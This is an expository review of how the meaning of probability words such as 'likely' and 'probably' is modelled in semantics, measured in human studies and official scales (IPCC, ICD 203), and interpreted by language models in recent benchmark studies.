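No probability measure fits all four. Adding up the probabilities on the "more likely" side counts Argentina, China and Denmark twice and Brazil and England once. The other side has the same total, so that total would have to exceed itself. Few English speakers would notice this. Holliday and Icard conclude that judgments about which inferences are valid can't show that "likely" involves probabilities that add up. Marushak, in *Probability Modals and Infinite Domains*, disputes the common view that their ranking undercuts the case for probabilistic theories.

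### "Likely" as an adjective

Something can be very likely, more likely than something else, or 80% likely. In *Gradable epistemic modals, probability, and scale structure* (2010), Lassiter therefore gives "likely" the kind of meaning linguists give adjectives such as "tall". Al is tall if his height exceeds a threshold, and the threshold depends on the context, since a tall jockey may be shorter than an average basketball player. Similarly, Lassiter holds that rain is likely if its probability exceeds a threshold that depends on the context, and that "possible", "probable", "likely" and "certain" all belong to a single scale from 0 to 1.

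This avoids the disjunction problem because probabilities can be added together. In *Modality, Scale Structure, and Scalar Reasoning*, Lassiter (2014) compares "likely" with "heavy" in this respect. A suitcase can be heavier than each of two others but lighter than the two together.

A movable threshold also helps explain an effect that a fixed threshold of one half can't. *Talking about probability* (2015) cites experiments by Windschitl and Wells showing that people's willingness to call an outcome "likely" depends on how many alternatives there are. Suppose Ajax has a 40% chance of winning. "Ajax is likely to win" sounds wrong if his only rival has the other 60%, but much better if ten rivals have 6% each.

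Constraint theorists can borrow this idea and let "It is likely to rain" permit all credences above a threshold that the context sets. Lassiter's account still differs from theirs because it lets the sentence be true or false in the ordinary way, depending on whether the probability of rain exceeds the threshold.

### Evidence, disagreement and truth

If "It will probably rain" is true or false, it must be about someone's probability of rain. Contextualists say the conversation determines whose evidence counts, which may be that of the speaker, everyone present or somebody else. On their view, the sentence is true if that evidence makes rain more likely than not.

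This gives contextualists an easy explanation of an example from Yu (2014), in *Epistemic modals under disjunction*. Someone has tossed a coin that is biased in an unknown direction, and a speaker says "It's likely heads or it's likely tails." If "likely" describes the coin's bias, the sentence is true whichever way the bias goes. On Yalcin's theory, Yu objects, the speaker could say this only if she could assert one of the two parts, and she can't. (Moss's rule for "or" avoids the problem by taking the two possible biases as cells.)

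But contextualists have trouble saying what the evidence is in other cases. In the example of Liem's green shirts, Eric can say "It is almost certainly the case that Liem is probably wearing green", but Madeleine, who has much less evidence, can't. Moss considers two paraphrases of "Liem is probably wearing green". If it means that the objective chance of green is high, Eric shouldn't be almost certain of it, because Liem is already dressed and the chance is either 0 or 1. If it means that the speaker's own evidence supports green, Madeleine could be almost certain of it too, since she knows what her evidence is.

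Eavesdroppers raise another problem for the view that "probably" describes a body of evidence. Suppose a woman who has just seen Liem in a red shirt overhears Eric say that Liem is probably wearing green, and she says "That's false. He isn't probably wearing green." Both remarks seem reasonable. But if Eric was describing only his own evidence, what he said was true and she is wrong to call it false. If he was describing evidence that included hers, he had no right to say it.

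Lennertz's *Credences are Beliefs about Probabilities* collects several replies. One is that people in a conversation may presuppose that they share the relevant evidence, so that one person's "87% likely" contradicts another's "not 87% likely". This doesn't explain how an eavesdropper can disagree with Eric, since he presupposes nothing about her. Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies suggest instead that a speaker introduces several claims into the conversation without committing himself to all of them, and that a listener can respond to one about a wider group's evidence. The eavesdropper can then reject the claim about a group that includes her, while Eric is still right about his own evidence.

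On the constraint view, Eric and the eavesdropper disagree because no credal state could satisfy both "He's probably wearing green" and "He isn't probably wearing green". They can disagree in this way without either of them describing any evidence.

Constraint theories have difficulty explaining truth. A set of worlds is true if it contains the actual world, but the actual world doesn't determine which credal state is correct. Constraint theorists can reply that saying "That's true" endorses a constraint and saying "That's false" rejects it. This reply works well enough while the question is open, but less well afterwards. When Ann looks out on a dry evening and says "It was likely to rain, but it didn't," she has a credence of 0 in rain, yet she seems to be stating a fact about the morning. Constraint theorists can naturally answer that "likely" here describes the evidence available that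 morning, but they would then be conceding that contextualists are right about some uses of the word.

### Confidence in what might be the case

People can be more or less confident that something might happen. Charlow (2018), in *Grading Modal Judgment*, argues that they couldn't be if "might" sentences expressed ordinary propositions about a speaker's information. Suppose "It might rain" is true at a world when Ann's information at that world leaves rain open. Suppose also that her information is the same at every world it leaves open, which follows if we treat "It must be raining, but it isn't" and "It may be raining, but maybe it can't be" as contradictions. If her information leaves rain open, "It might rain" is true at every world she considers possible, so her credence in it is 1. If her information rules rain out, her credence is 0, so she can never have a credence in between, such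 as 0.6.

Credal sets, such as Rothschild's, can't represent intermediate confidence in "It might rain" either, because every measure in the set would have to give that sentence a probability of 0 or 1.

Moss avoids it by changing what the confidence is about. On her account, to think it probable that it might rain is to have a credence above one half in an ordinary proposition, that one of the cells on which it might rain is true. Charlow calls this proposition a proxy and objects that people seem to be confident in the "might" claim itself. Suppose you think there is a 2% chance that there is a small chance that your well water is unsafe, and you want to drink the water unless there is that small chance. Your decision depends on the 2%, and drinking makes less sense as that number rises.

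Moss could say that the 2% is your credence in an ordinary proposition, perhaps that a nearby aquifer is contaminated. Charlow replies that there may be no such proposition, because you could simply start with the 2%. The example is less decisive than it looks, because the 2% has to enter the decision separately only for someone who cares about the risk itself. If the small chance is 1 in 100, the overall probability that the water is unsafe on this account is 0.02 × 0.01, or 1 in 5,000, and someone who only wants to avoid unsafe water can decide by that number alone.

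Charlow's own theory lets credences apply directly to the contents of "might" sentences. Ordinary propositions are sets of worlds, and "It might rain" denotes the set of all sets of worlds that include at least one rainy world. Credences in such sets obey the usual rules of probability. Adding another "might" in front gives a set of sets of sets of worlds, and so on without limit. Moss had called a similar hierarchy arcane. Charlow answers that people can treat anything, including different ways of representing the world, as a set of alternatives for some purpose. He claims that his theory explains more directly than Moss's how confidence in the content of a "might" sentence guides action, but not that Moss's theory fails.

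### Whether credences are beliefs about probabilities

The case for constraints began with the claim that no set of plain propositions captures Ann's credence of 0.5 in rain. Lennertz defends the opposing view that her credence is just a belief that the probability of rain is 0.5. If so, sentences could communicate credences by expressing plain propositions about probability.

Mark Schroeder argues against any such identification. Suppose people believe some proposition Q exactly when they have a credence of 0.5 in rain. If Q were compatible with rain, someone could be certain of both. She would then believe Q but have a credence of 1 in rain, which contradicts the supposition, so Q must be incompatible with rain. Q must also be incompatible with no rain, since someone certain of both would have a credence of 0 in rain. Q is therefore a contradiction, because either rain or no rain must be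 true.

Lennertz accepts the proof but thinks it refutes only the claim that one proposition Q works for everybody, since the proposition can vary with a person's evidence. Take three equally likely worlds, with rain in the first two and not in the third. Ann learns that the second world isn't actual, and Ben learns that the first isn't. Each now has a credence of 1/2 in rain. For Ann, the proposition that rain is 50% likely is true in the first and third worlds, while for Ben it is true in the second and third. Lennertz compares this to a woman who believes different things when she thinks "I am sitting on the couch now" at noon and again at ten past.

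The reply protects the view from the proof, but the view then faces the same difficulties as contextualism. If the reply is right, Ann and Ben believe different propositions when they both say "There's a 50% chance of rain", yet they appear to agree. On the constraint view, they agree because their credences satisfy the same constraint.

### Thresholds and "must"

Nobody can say exactly where the threshold for "likely" is, which is a problem for any theory that has one. If a probability of 0.9 is enough for "likely", and lowering it by 0.001 never makes a difference, then after 400 such steps 0.5 is enough as well. Lassiter and Goodman (2017), in *Adjectival vagueness in a bayesian model of interpretation*, adopt the philosopher Dorothy Edgington's view that such arguments fail because many small uncertainties add up. Suppose a listener thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere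 between 0.5 and 0.9. The probability that it falls within any given step is 1 in 400, so each step is almost certain to be correct even though one of them must be wrong.

Listeners can also work out roughly where a threshold is. If the threshold for "likely" were close to 0, the word would apply to nearly everything and listeners would learn almost nothing from it, and if it were close to 1, speakers could hardly ever use it. In Lassiter and Goodman's model, listeners reason about the threshold and the thing described together, and settle on values that would make the word worth saying. For constraint theorists, then, a sentence has a definite constraint only once the threshold is fixed, and a listener may have to spread her confidence over several constraints.

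Accounts can also differ on how high a credence "must" requires. If "It might rain" permits any credence above 0, and "It must be raining" is true when "It might not be raining" isn't, then "must" requires a credence of 1. That seems too strict for someone who sees wet umbrellas and says "It must be raining." On Lassiter's account, which follows a proposal by Swanson, "might" requires a probability above some threshold θ, and "must" requires a probability above 1 − θ. If θ is 0.05, a probability of 0.96 is enough for "must".

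The looser rule also has problems. If rain and wind are independent and each has a probability of 0.96, then under this rule it must be raining and it must be windy, but it's not true that it must be both raining and windy, because the probability of both is about 0.92. Someone holding one of a thousand lottery tickets can surely say that the ticket might win, which requires θ to be below 0.001 and so raises the threshold for "must" back above 0.999. Letting θ vary with context helps, but not if a speaker uses both words in one conversation. The alternative is to keep the strict requirement and, like Moss, weaken what it takes to accept an assertion, so that a listener needn't be certain.

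"It is raining" and "It must be raining" are not interchangeable, even with a strict "must". *The Orthologic of Epistemic Modals* (Holliday and Mandelkern, 2022) gives the example of a fair coin that someone has flipped out of sight. The probability that it landed heads is about 0.5, but the probability that it must have landed heads is close to 0.

Schulz used the same kind of gap to object to entailment between constraints. Holliday and Mandelkern see no conflict, because one logic can describe which sentences you must accept if you fully accept others, while another describes which inferences preserve truth and probability. Inclusion between constraints belongs to the first logic. Moss's rules can give the low probability in the coin example, but only if the cells don't settle how the coin landed. If the cells are heads and tails, the credence that the coin must have landed heads is 0.5,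 because that claim is certain given heads.

### What a speaker implies by a weak word

A speaker with a credence of 0.95 in rain satisfies the constraint of "It will probably rain", but saying it would still be a little misleading. Linguists explain this by separating what a sentence means from what listeners infer from the speaker's choice of words.

The standard example of a scalar inference involves "some". "Some of the students passed" is true if all of them passed, but listeners usually conclude that not all did. They reason that "all" would have been more informative and just as easy to say, so the speaker would have used it if she could. The inference is called scalar because "some" and "all" belong to a scale of weaker and stronger words. "Probably" and "almost certainly" belong to another scale, so a listener who hears "It will probably rain" can infer that the speaker wasn't in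 a position to say "almost certainly".

A speaker can cancel the inference without contradicting herself, as in "It will probably rain, in fact it's almost certain." The inference also tends to disappear when "probably" is inside a longer sentence. If a coach says "If it will probably rain, bring a coat", players who think rain is almost certain still bring their coats. Both facts would be hard to explain if "probably" literally excluded high credences. The inference also depends on the listener assuming that the speaker is trying to be informative, so it is weaker when she may be hedging out of politeness.

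Probabilistic models of interpretation, like Lassiter and Goodman's, make this reasoning quantitative. Suppose a speaker's credence is 0.55, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.95, and a listener initially finds the four equally likely. "Probably" is literally true of all four, "slightly better than even" only of 0.55, and "almost certainly" only of 0.95. A literal listener who hears "probably" therefore still finds all four equally likely. A speaker who anticipates this chooses each phrase in proportion to the probability that a literal listener would assign to her actual credence after hearing it. If her credence is 0.95, that probability is 25% for "probably" and 100% for "almost certainly", so she says "probably" one time in five. If it is 0.7 or 0.8, she always says "probably", because neither of the other phrases is true. A more sophisticated listener infers her credence from how she chooses phrases.

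| Speaker's credence | Literal listener's probability after "probably" | How often the speaker says "probably" | Sophisticated listener's probability after "probably" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 25% | 20% | 8% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 100% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 100% | 42% |
| 0.95 | 25% | 20% | 8% |

The literal meaning is flat across the range, but the interpretation peaks in the middle. If the speaker anticipates the sophisticated listener, and the listener reasons backwards once more, the probability of each outer value falls to 1 in 28, or about 4%. The model doesn't rule out 0.95, as it should not, because speakers sometimes choose a weaker phrase than they could.

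### Predictions that data could test

Suppose researchers ask people what number they have in mind after hearing "It will probably rain", and most answers fall near 0.7. These answers alone can't show whether "probably" means roughly 0.7, or whether it covers every probability above a threshold and listeners infer a narrower range from the speaker's choice of words.

Asking people whether they accept a sentence as true can distinguish the two accounts of "probably". If the word has a wide literal meaning, people who know that the probability of rain is 0.95 should tend to accept "It will probably rain", even if they would have chosen a stronger phrase. People should also accept both "probably" and "almost certainly" for some credences near the top of the scale. If "probably" means roughly 0.7, acceptance should fall off on both sides of that value, even when the word is inside an "if" clause.

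Theories with a movable threshold also predict that people will accept "likely" at lower probabilities when the remaining probability is spread over many alternatives. If the threshold is uncertain, acceptance should rise gradually with probability instead of jumping at one half. Kratzer's ranking of worlds predicts nothing about numbers unless ranks are linked to probabilities, so it is harder to test this way.

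Researchers can also change which phrases are available. If the speaker in the example can't say "almost certainly", she always has to say "probably" at 0.95, and the sophisticated listener's probability for 0.95 rises from 8% to 31%. If "probably" had a fixed meaning near 0.7, there would be no reason to expect this shift.

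## Human studies: the numbers people attach to probability words

People attach very different numbers to the same phrase. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, discovered this in 1951, after he helped write an official estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind. He said about 65 to 35 in favour, which surprised the official, who had taken the phrase to mean something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

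As a remedy, Kent proposed fixed numerical meanings for five phrases. He put "almost certain" at 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" at 75%, give or take 12. He later accepted "highly likely" as a synonym for "almost certain" and "likely" as a synonym for "probable". The table compares his proposal with a survey, the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*. Its last column shows the range of the middle half of the survey answers.

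| Phrase | Kent's value | Kent's range | Middle half of survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% | 90–98% |
| Highly likely | 93% | 87–99% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 75% | 63–87% | 65–75% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% | 60–75% |
| About even | 50% | 40–60% | 50% |

Kent never persuaded the intelligence agencies to adopt his table. Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought he was giving language a bogus precision. A table was also more necessary for some phrases than for others. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

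### Averages of single numbers

In the simplest kind of study, people read a list of phrases and write one number beside each. Sarah Lichtenstein and J. Robert Newman did this with 188 employees in 1967. They found, as others did later, that the numbers for a phrase and its opposite don't always add up to 100%. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz found in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* that "likely" is closer to 50% than "unlikely" is, and that the same holds for most such pairs.

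Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, collected the averages for 52 expressions from 20 studies. The people in these studies included students, doctors and science writers, but their averages for most expressions were similar. Mosteller and Youtz also found that adding "very" or a negation roughly halves an expression's distance from the end of the scale. For example, if "likely" is 70%, which is 30 points from certainty, "very likely" is about 15 points from certainty (85%) and "unlikely" is about 15 points from impossibility (15%).

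Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, combined 21 studies published between 1967 and 2018. Their averages for 35 phrases run from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", with "perhaps" at 50% and "reasonably possible" at 62%. They conclude that there is a consensus across studies, which seems generous, because for 29 of the 35 phrases the studies differed by more than chance would explain. They also take the even spacing of the averages as evidence that people interpret the phrases linearly, but the averages would also look evenly spaced if researchers had picked phrases to cover the whole scale.

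Hardly anyone can think that "impossible" means 7%. But nobody can answer below 0%, so careless answers can only push the average up. If 93 people out of 100 answer 0% and the other seven misread the question and answer 100%, the average is 7%, a number that none of them gave. (Mosteller and Youtz put "impossible" at 1%.)

Averages in the middle of the scale can be just as misleading. An average of 70% for "likely" could mean that everyone answered 70%, or that half answered 50% and half 90%. Vogel and colleagues cite a range of 50% to 95% for "likely" from Reagan and colleagues' study of 115 people. Averages for large groups can agree closely even when the people in each group don't. Kong, Barnett and Mosteller, in *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, found that doctors, medical students and other professionals gave almost the same median values for 12 expressions.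 Seven of those expressions ranked in the same order as in an earlier study, but with different values.

### Disagreement between people and ranges within them

In 1982, Ruth Beyth-Marom tested whether people disagreed because they saw the phrases in bare lists, without context. She asked a group of political forecasters to translate 14 common phrases into numbers twice, first in isolation and then in paragraphs from their own organisation's reports. The forecasters disagreed more about most of the phrases when they saw them in context. Budescu and Wallsten (1995), in *Processing Linguistic Probabilities*, list her possible explanations, which include that the paragraphs contained other vague terms, such as "hostile activities", and that the forecasters mixed in their own opinions about the events.

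Beyth-Marom also grouped 19 phrases into seven ranges as a standard vocabulary. Any such range has to cover a lot of disagreement. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* cites her work for interpretations of "likely" ranging from 0.3 to 0.8. Each forecaster might have a precise number in mind but disagree with the others about which one, so this spread doesn't show that "likely" covers the whole range for any one person.

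To separate the two possibilities, researchers have to ask each person for a range. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (*Measuring the Vague Meanings of Probability Terms*, 1986) asked people for the lowest and highest probability that each phrase could represent. The typical range was about 0.1 wide for "almost certain" and more than 0.5 wide for "possible". Only a few phrases seem to have a precise meaning for individuals. In a later study by Robert Hamm, the median range was zero for just three of 19 phrases: "absolutely impossible", "toss-up" and "absolutely certain".

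People also vary in how they use probability words when they choose the words themselves. In a 1988 experiment that Budescu and Wallsten describe, 20 people put the chances on 11 spinners into words, six times each. They used 111 different phrases, and each person used the same phrase for a range of chances. In about half the cases, the use of a phrase varied more within one person than between people.

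### Membership functions

A range shows where a phrase starts and stops applying, but not which probabilities it fits best. A membership function adds this information by giving each probability a value from 0 (the phrase doesn't fit at all) to 1 (it fits perfectly). The function isn't a probability distribution, and its values needn't sum to 1, since a phrase can fit many probabilities perfectly.

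Wallsten and colleagues obtained these curves without asking anyone for numbers. *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases* (Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox, 1987) describes the method. Twenty graduate students looked at pairs of spinners, each divided into a red and a yellow part, with a phrase such as "likely" above them. They used a joystick to move an arrow towards the spinner whose chance of landing on yellow better fitted the phrase, and moved it further if the difference in fit was larger. Six spinners make 15 pairs, and from the 15 answers the researchers calculated six values, one for each spinner, that best accounted for the strength of the student's preferences. In a simpler version, the students saw one spinner at a time and rated how well the phrase described it. The two methods gave curves of similar shape, but those from direct ratings were broader.

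Suppose one person's curve for "probably" passes through these points:

| Probability | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well "probably" fits | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The peak is at 0.7, which is a natural answer if she has to give a single number. Another way to reduce the curve to one number is to average the probabilities, weighting each by how well the phrase fits it:

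W = Σ p·μ(p) / Σ μ(p) = 2.16 / 3 = 0.72,

where μ(p) is the fit at probability p. If she has to give a range, her answer depends on how good a fit she requires. Requiring at least 0.5 gives a range from 0.6 to 0.8, and requiring at least 0.2 gives 0.5 to 0.9. Budescu and Wallsten suggest that people who answer with a single number do so by requiring a perfect fit. Her 0.7 would then be compatible with a broad curve or a very narrow one, so studies that collect only single numbers can't measure how vague a phrase is to the people who use it.

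Most of the curves researchers have obtained are broad with a single peak, but a sizeable minority rise or fall all the way to the end of the scale. The curves vary a lot between people, and even their shape can differ for the same phrase. In one of Budescu and Wallsten's experiments, 44% of the curves for "very good chance" had a single peak and another 44% rose steadily.

The curves can also predict what people do in other tasks. In the same experiment, some participants, the forecasters, described the chances of winning lotteries in words, and others then bid for the lotteries. The bids were generally consistent with the bidders' own curves for those words. The experiment also gives a rough measure of how well the words conveyed the probabilities. In about half the cases, the phrase fitted the intended probability perfectly on the bidder's curve, or at least better than any other phrase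 the forecaster used. Budescu and Wallsten call this remarkable given how many phrases the forecasters used, but in the other half the bidder would have thought a different phrase more suitable.

### Do the curves rule out sharp edges?

In the simplest constraint theory, "It is likely to rain" permits every credence above a threshold and no others. On that theory, the membership curve for "likely" would jump from 0 to 1 at the threshold and stay at 1. The curves researchers find usually slope, and many fall again near the top of the probability scale.

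The slope is evidence against a sharp threshold only if it appears in the curves of individuals. Suppose 100 people each have a sharp threshold for "likely", with the thresholds spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.9. The share of people who accept "likely" will then rise gradually with the probability. At 0.7, half will accept it, although 0.7 isn't a borderline case for anybody. Reagan and colleagues published pooled curves of this kind, and Budescu and Wallsten point out that such curves measure differences between people. Rapoport and colleagues go further and call it meaningless to average different individuals' curves.

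Individual curves slope too, but this may be partly due to how researchers ask the question. Psychologists have found that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, even though a number is either odd or not. Someone who moves an arrow to show how well "likely" fits 0.6 may likewise be rating how typical 0.6 is of likely events, without thinking that the word is only partly true of it. She may also be unsure how high a probability must be to count as "likely", and her rating could reflect how confident she is that 0.6 is above that threshold, as in Lassiter and Goodman's account of vagueness.

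Uncertainty about a minimum can't explain why a curve falls near the top, since a higher probability exceeds every threshold that a lower one does. Constraint theorists can say that "likely" is still true at 0.95 but that people rate it lower because "almost certain" would be more informative. In a 1991 experiment, Samuel Fillenbaum and colleagues added phrases such as "very likely" and "almost certain" to the list. Wallsten and Budescu (1995), in *A review of human linguistic probability processing*, report that this did not change people's curves for "likely" but did make people less inclined to judge "likely" the most appropriate phrase for certain events.

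This result supports distinguishing the probabilities a word covers from when people choose to use it. It gives less support to the explanation of the falling curves, because making stronger phrases available should have made the curve for "likely" fall more steeply. Constraint theorists could reply that English speakers know "almost certain" whether or not it is on the list. A more direct test would ask each person whether "likely" is true at 95%, rather than how well it fits.

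The width of the curves is easier to reconcile with constraints, because if a constraint permits many credences, a phrase should fit many probabilities. Setting a minimum fit also turns a curve into a set with sharp edges, such as 0.6 to 0.8 in the example. A theorist can therefore accept the curves and still keep constraints, by holding that how good a fit the speaker or listener requires depends on the situation.

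### Why "possible" splits people

Mosteller and Youtz found agreement between studies except on "possible", which had distinctly different meanings for different people. Kent had already noticed two of these meanings. In the first, "possible" covers everything between impossibility and certainty, so it is possible for any horse in a ten-horse race to win, however poor its chances. In the second, it means a low probability, below perhaps 40%, 30% or 20%, and comes last in the series "certain, probable, possible".

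A person with the first meaning in mind has no good way to answer when a researcher asks for one number. She might choose 50% because it is the middle of the range, while someone with the second meaning in mind might choose 15%. Their average answer, about 33%, represents neither meaning. On a constraint theory, the first meaning is the literal one, and listeners can infer the second by reasoning that a speaker who thought the event probable would have said so.

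Kent wanted analysts to use "possible" only in the first sense, for important events whose odds they couldn't estimate, and never to write "serious possibility" or "distinct possibility". Readers would then take "possible" as a warning to prepare for an event, without reading a probability into it.

### How the event and the wording change the number

In 1984 the US National Weather Service allowed forecasters to use "chance" of rain only for probabilities of 30%, 40% and 50%, so forecasters were used to the word having a fixed meaning. Yet when Wallsten, Fillenbaum and James Cox asked weather forecasters about medical examples, the forecasters' interpretations of the word depended on how common the event was. On average, they took "chance" to mean 39% when the event was an ankle twisted in a soccer game being sprained and not broken, but 18% when it was life-threatening effects from a flu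 shot. The second figure is below the 30% minimum for rain. Budescu and Wallsten conclude that the meanings of such words cannot be set by rule.

People give a higher number for "probable" snow in the North Carolina mountains in December than in October, but the word may mean the same thing in both months. Suppose "It will probably snow" always requires only a credence above 0.5. A listener who already had a credence of 0.9 in December can keep it, while one who had a credence of 0.2 in October has to raise it, perhaps to just over 0.5. They would give different numbers even though the phrase set the same constraint. To find out whether the constraint had changed, researchers would need to know what people believed before they heard the phrase.

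The severity of an outcome also seems to affect how people read a probability phrase. Elke Weber and Denis Hilton found that people read higher probabilities into the same phrase when it described a more serious medical condition. But serious illnesses are usually rarer than mild ones, so the effects of severity and base rates are hard to separate in such examples. In another study, cancer patients responded similarly whether the phrases described death or illness as a side effect of a blood transfusion. Whether an outcome is welcome can also matter. For 24 French expressions, people on average gave higher numbers when the sentence was about a child passing a test than when it was about a child failing it.

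Negative wording has an effect that a probability scale may miss, which Teigen (2025) calls directionality. "There is a chance of rain" draws attention to the possibility that it will rain, and "It is doubtful that it will rain" to the possibility that it won't. Someone who takes both to mean 30% might still pack an umbrella after hearing the first but not the second. A constraint on credences in rain would be the same for both sentences, so it wouldn't capture this difference.

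### Two official scales

Some organisations now publish the kind of scale Kent wanted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses one in its reports. American intelligence analysts follow the one in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203).

| Phrase | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
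| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

The IPCC defines "likely" as a probability of 66% to 100% and "very likely" as 90% to 100%, so everything that is very likely is also likely. A scientist whose credence is 93% can truthfully use either phrase, though "very likely" would give her readers more information. The IPCC also lets its authors treat the boundaries as fuzzy.

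ICD 203 divides the scale into separate bands instead. An analyst with a credence of 0.93 must not write "likely", because that means a probability between 55% and 80%. A listener would ordinarily infer that a speaker who says "likely" would have used a stronger phrase if she could, and ICD 203 makes this inference part of the definition. A reader used to intelligence reports could therefore wrongly assume that "likely" in a climate report excludes 90%.

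The survey answers for "likely" fit the American band better than the IPCC's range of 66% to 100%. The middle half of the answers, from 65% to 75%, lies within the American band but overlaps only the bottom of the IPCC's range. However, someone who thinks "likely" covers the IPCC's whole range could still give 70% as her best single number, so the answers don't show that people use the word in the American sense.

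Readers do not automatically adopt an official scale. In experiments by Budescu and colleagues, members of the public read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probabilities the authors had in mind. Their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they had access to the official definitions. Later experiments in 24 countries found the same tendency, but printing the numerical range beside each phrase brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

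The tendency also appears outside climate change. Wallsten and Budescu describe two laboratory studies in which people who received verbal forecasts generally gave numbers closer to 50% than the senders had intended. Near the ends of the scale, part of the difference could come from the same effect that gives "impossible" an average of 7%. If the intended value is 95%, a reader's estimate can be at most 5 points too high but up to 95 points too low.

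Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, set the boundaries of their scales according to how people already used the phrases. People understood these scales better than those of the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and the UK's Defence Intelligence. Membership functions were especially effective for setting the boundaries. With them, the boundary between "likely" and "very likely" can go where the two phrases' curves cross. The new climate scale used four phrases with separate bands, so it may be easier to understand than the IPCC's, but it gives up the rule that whatever is very likely is also likely.

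## Comprehension tests: how language models read probability words

Researchers test how a language model reads probability words mainly by asking it for numbers or inferences. The numbers show roughly where the model places a phrase between 0 and 100%, while the inferences show whether it can identify what follows from a statement such as "It will probably rain".

In 2022, Damien Sileo and Marie-Francine Moens tested models on choosing between two probability phrases and on reasoning with several at once. These tasks were hard for models of the time, though training on human ratings helped. In 2024, Tang and colleagues compared the numbers models gave these phrases in English and Chinese, in four kinds of context. GPT-4's numbers for Chinese prompts differed from those of American readers, but Belem, Kelly and colleagues note in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and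 Humans* (2024) that Chinese speakers may use the words differently.

### Estimating somebody else's confidence

If a researcher tells a model "It's likely to rain" and asks for the chance of rain, the answer may depend on the model's own estimate of that chance as well as on the word "likely". Belem and colleagues therefore attributed each hedge to a named speaker. They gave the model a sentence such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable Sonia thought rain was. They used claims that no reader could check, for example that the speaker's boss has two pets.

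The study tested ten models on 14 phrases. It also asked 94 people in the United States 28 questions each of the same kind, which gave 188 human answers for every phrase. A model's score for each answer was the percentage of human answers that matched it exactly. For example, if a quarter of the human answers for "likely" were 70, a model that answered 70 would score 25. A model that always gave the most common human answer would have averaged 27.6 across the phrases.

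Google's Gemini scored 25.4 and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 24.4, while individual people averaged only 17.6. Seven of the ten models beat that human average. Two small models, OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B, did much worse, with 11.1 and 8.1. (The number in such names is the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets.)

The high scores don't mean that GPT-4 understands "likely" better than people do. Someone who always takes "likely" to mean 60% understands her own word, but she scores badly because most people answer something else. The models' answers for each phrase also varied much less than people's. GPT-4 therefore resembles an average reader, and a researcher who used it to simulate a group of readers would miss most of their disagreement.

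### When the model knows whether the claim is true

Belem and colleagues then repeated the test with 60 claims based on easy trivia questions. Half were true, typically claims like "the capital of Peru is Lima", and half were false. The models' scores fell by 4.3 points on average, compared with 0.9 for people. The six best models also gave the same phrase a number that was 7 points lower on average when the claim was false than when it was true. The gap for "possible" was 49.5 points.

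In another test, with 400 school science claims, nine of the ten models showed gaps of about 6 to 17 points. The gap also persisted when the researchers used the models' probabilities for all possible answers, not just the top one. Belem and colleagues conclude that the models confuse their own belief about a claim with the speaker's.

Answers could reasonably depend to some extent on whether the claim is true. If Sonia believes it is possible that Lima is the capital of Peru, her credence could be almost anything, and a listener who assumes that she knows some geography can guess that it is high. "Very likely" fits a much narrower range of credences, which could explain why the gap was so large for "possible". But people could reason in the same way, and their answers depended far less on whether the claim was true.

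The distortion can also affect what a model writes. In June 2024, Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two passages with the same structure, each about scientists who thought something "probable". When the claim was that humans are the main cause of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that the scientists "conclude" it, but when the claim was that early vaccination makes autism more likely, it mentioned only a "possible link". The vaccine headline misreports how confident the scientists in the passage were, though many people would prefer its weaker wording. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

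### Numbers for phrases on their own

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested probability phrases without a speaker or a claim. They gave 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, eleven phrases from "impossible" to "certain" and asked each model ten times what probability each phrase describes. The prompt defined 0 as "will not happen" and 100 as "will happen" because some models had reversed the scale in preliminary tests. They compared the models' answers with Mosteller and Youtz's averages for humans.

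The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people and agreed closely with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They differed most from people on "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. The human average combines answers from people who take the word to mean a low probability and people who take it to cover a wider range. A model that took it in the wider sense could reasonably answer 50, the middle of the range.

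Apart from the three fixed points, the models generally gave higher numbers than people. In the abstract, Petridis and colleagues stress a "systematic upward bias" for negative phrases such as "unlikely" and "improbable", but the models also gave higher numbers for "likely" and "probable". The bias for negative phrases and the bias for positive ones differed by only 2.1 points on average. This difference was borderline significant, and it was no longer significant when the models had to explain their answers. In the body of the paper, they call this difference "suggestive rather than established".

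They also added the numbers for phrases with opposite meanings:

| Pair | Sum for models | Sum for people |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible / certain | 99.9 | 98 |
| Very unlikely / very likely | 95.7 | 93 |
| Improbable / probable | 91.3 | 84 |
| Unlikely / likely | 95.7 | 85 |

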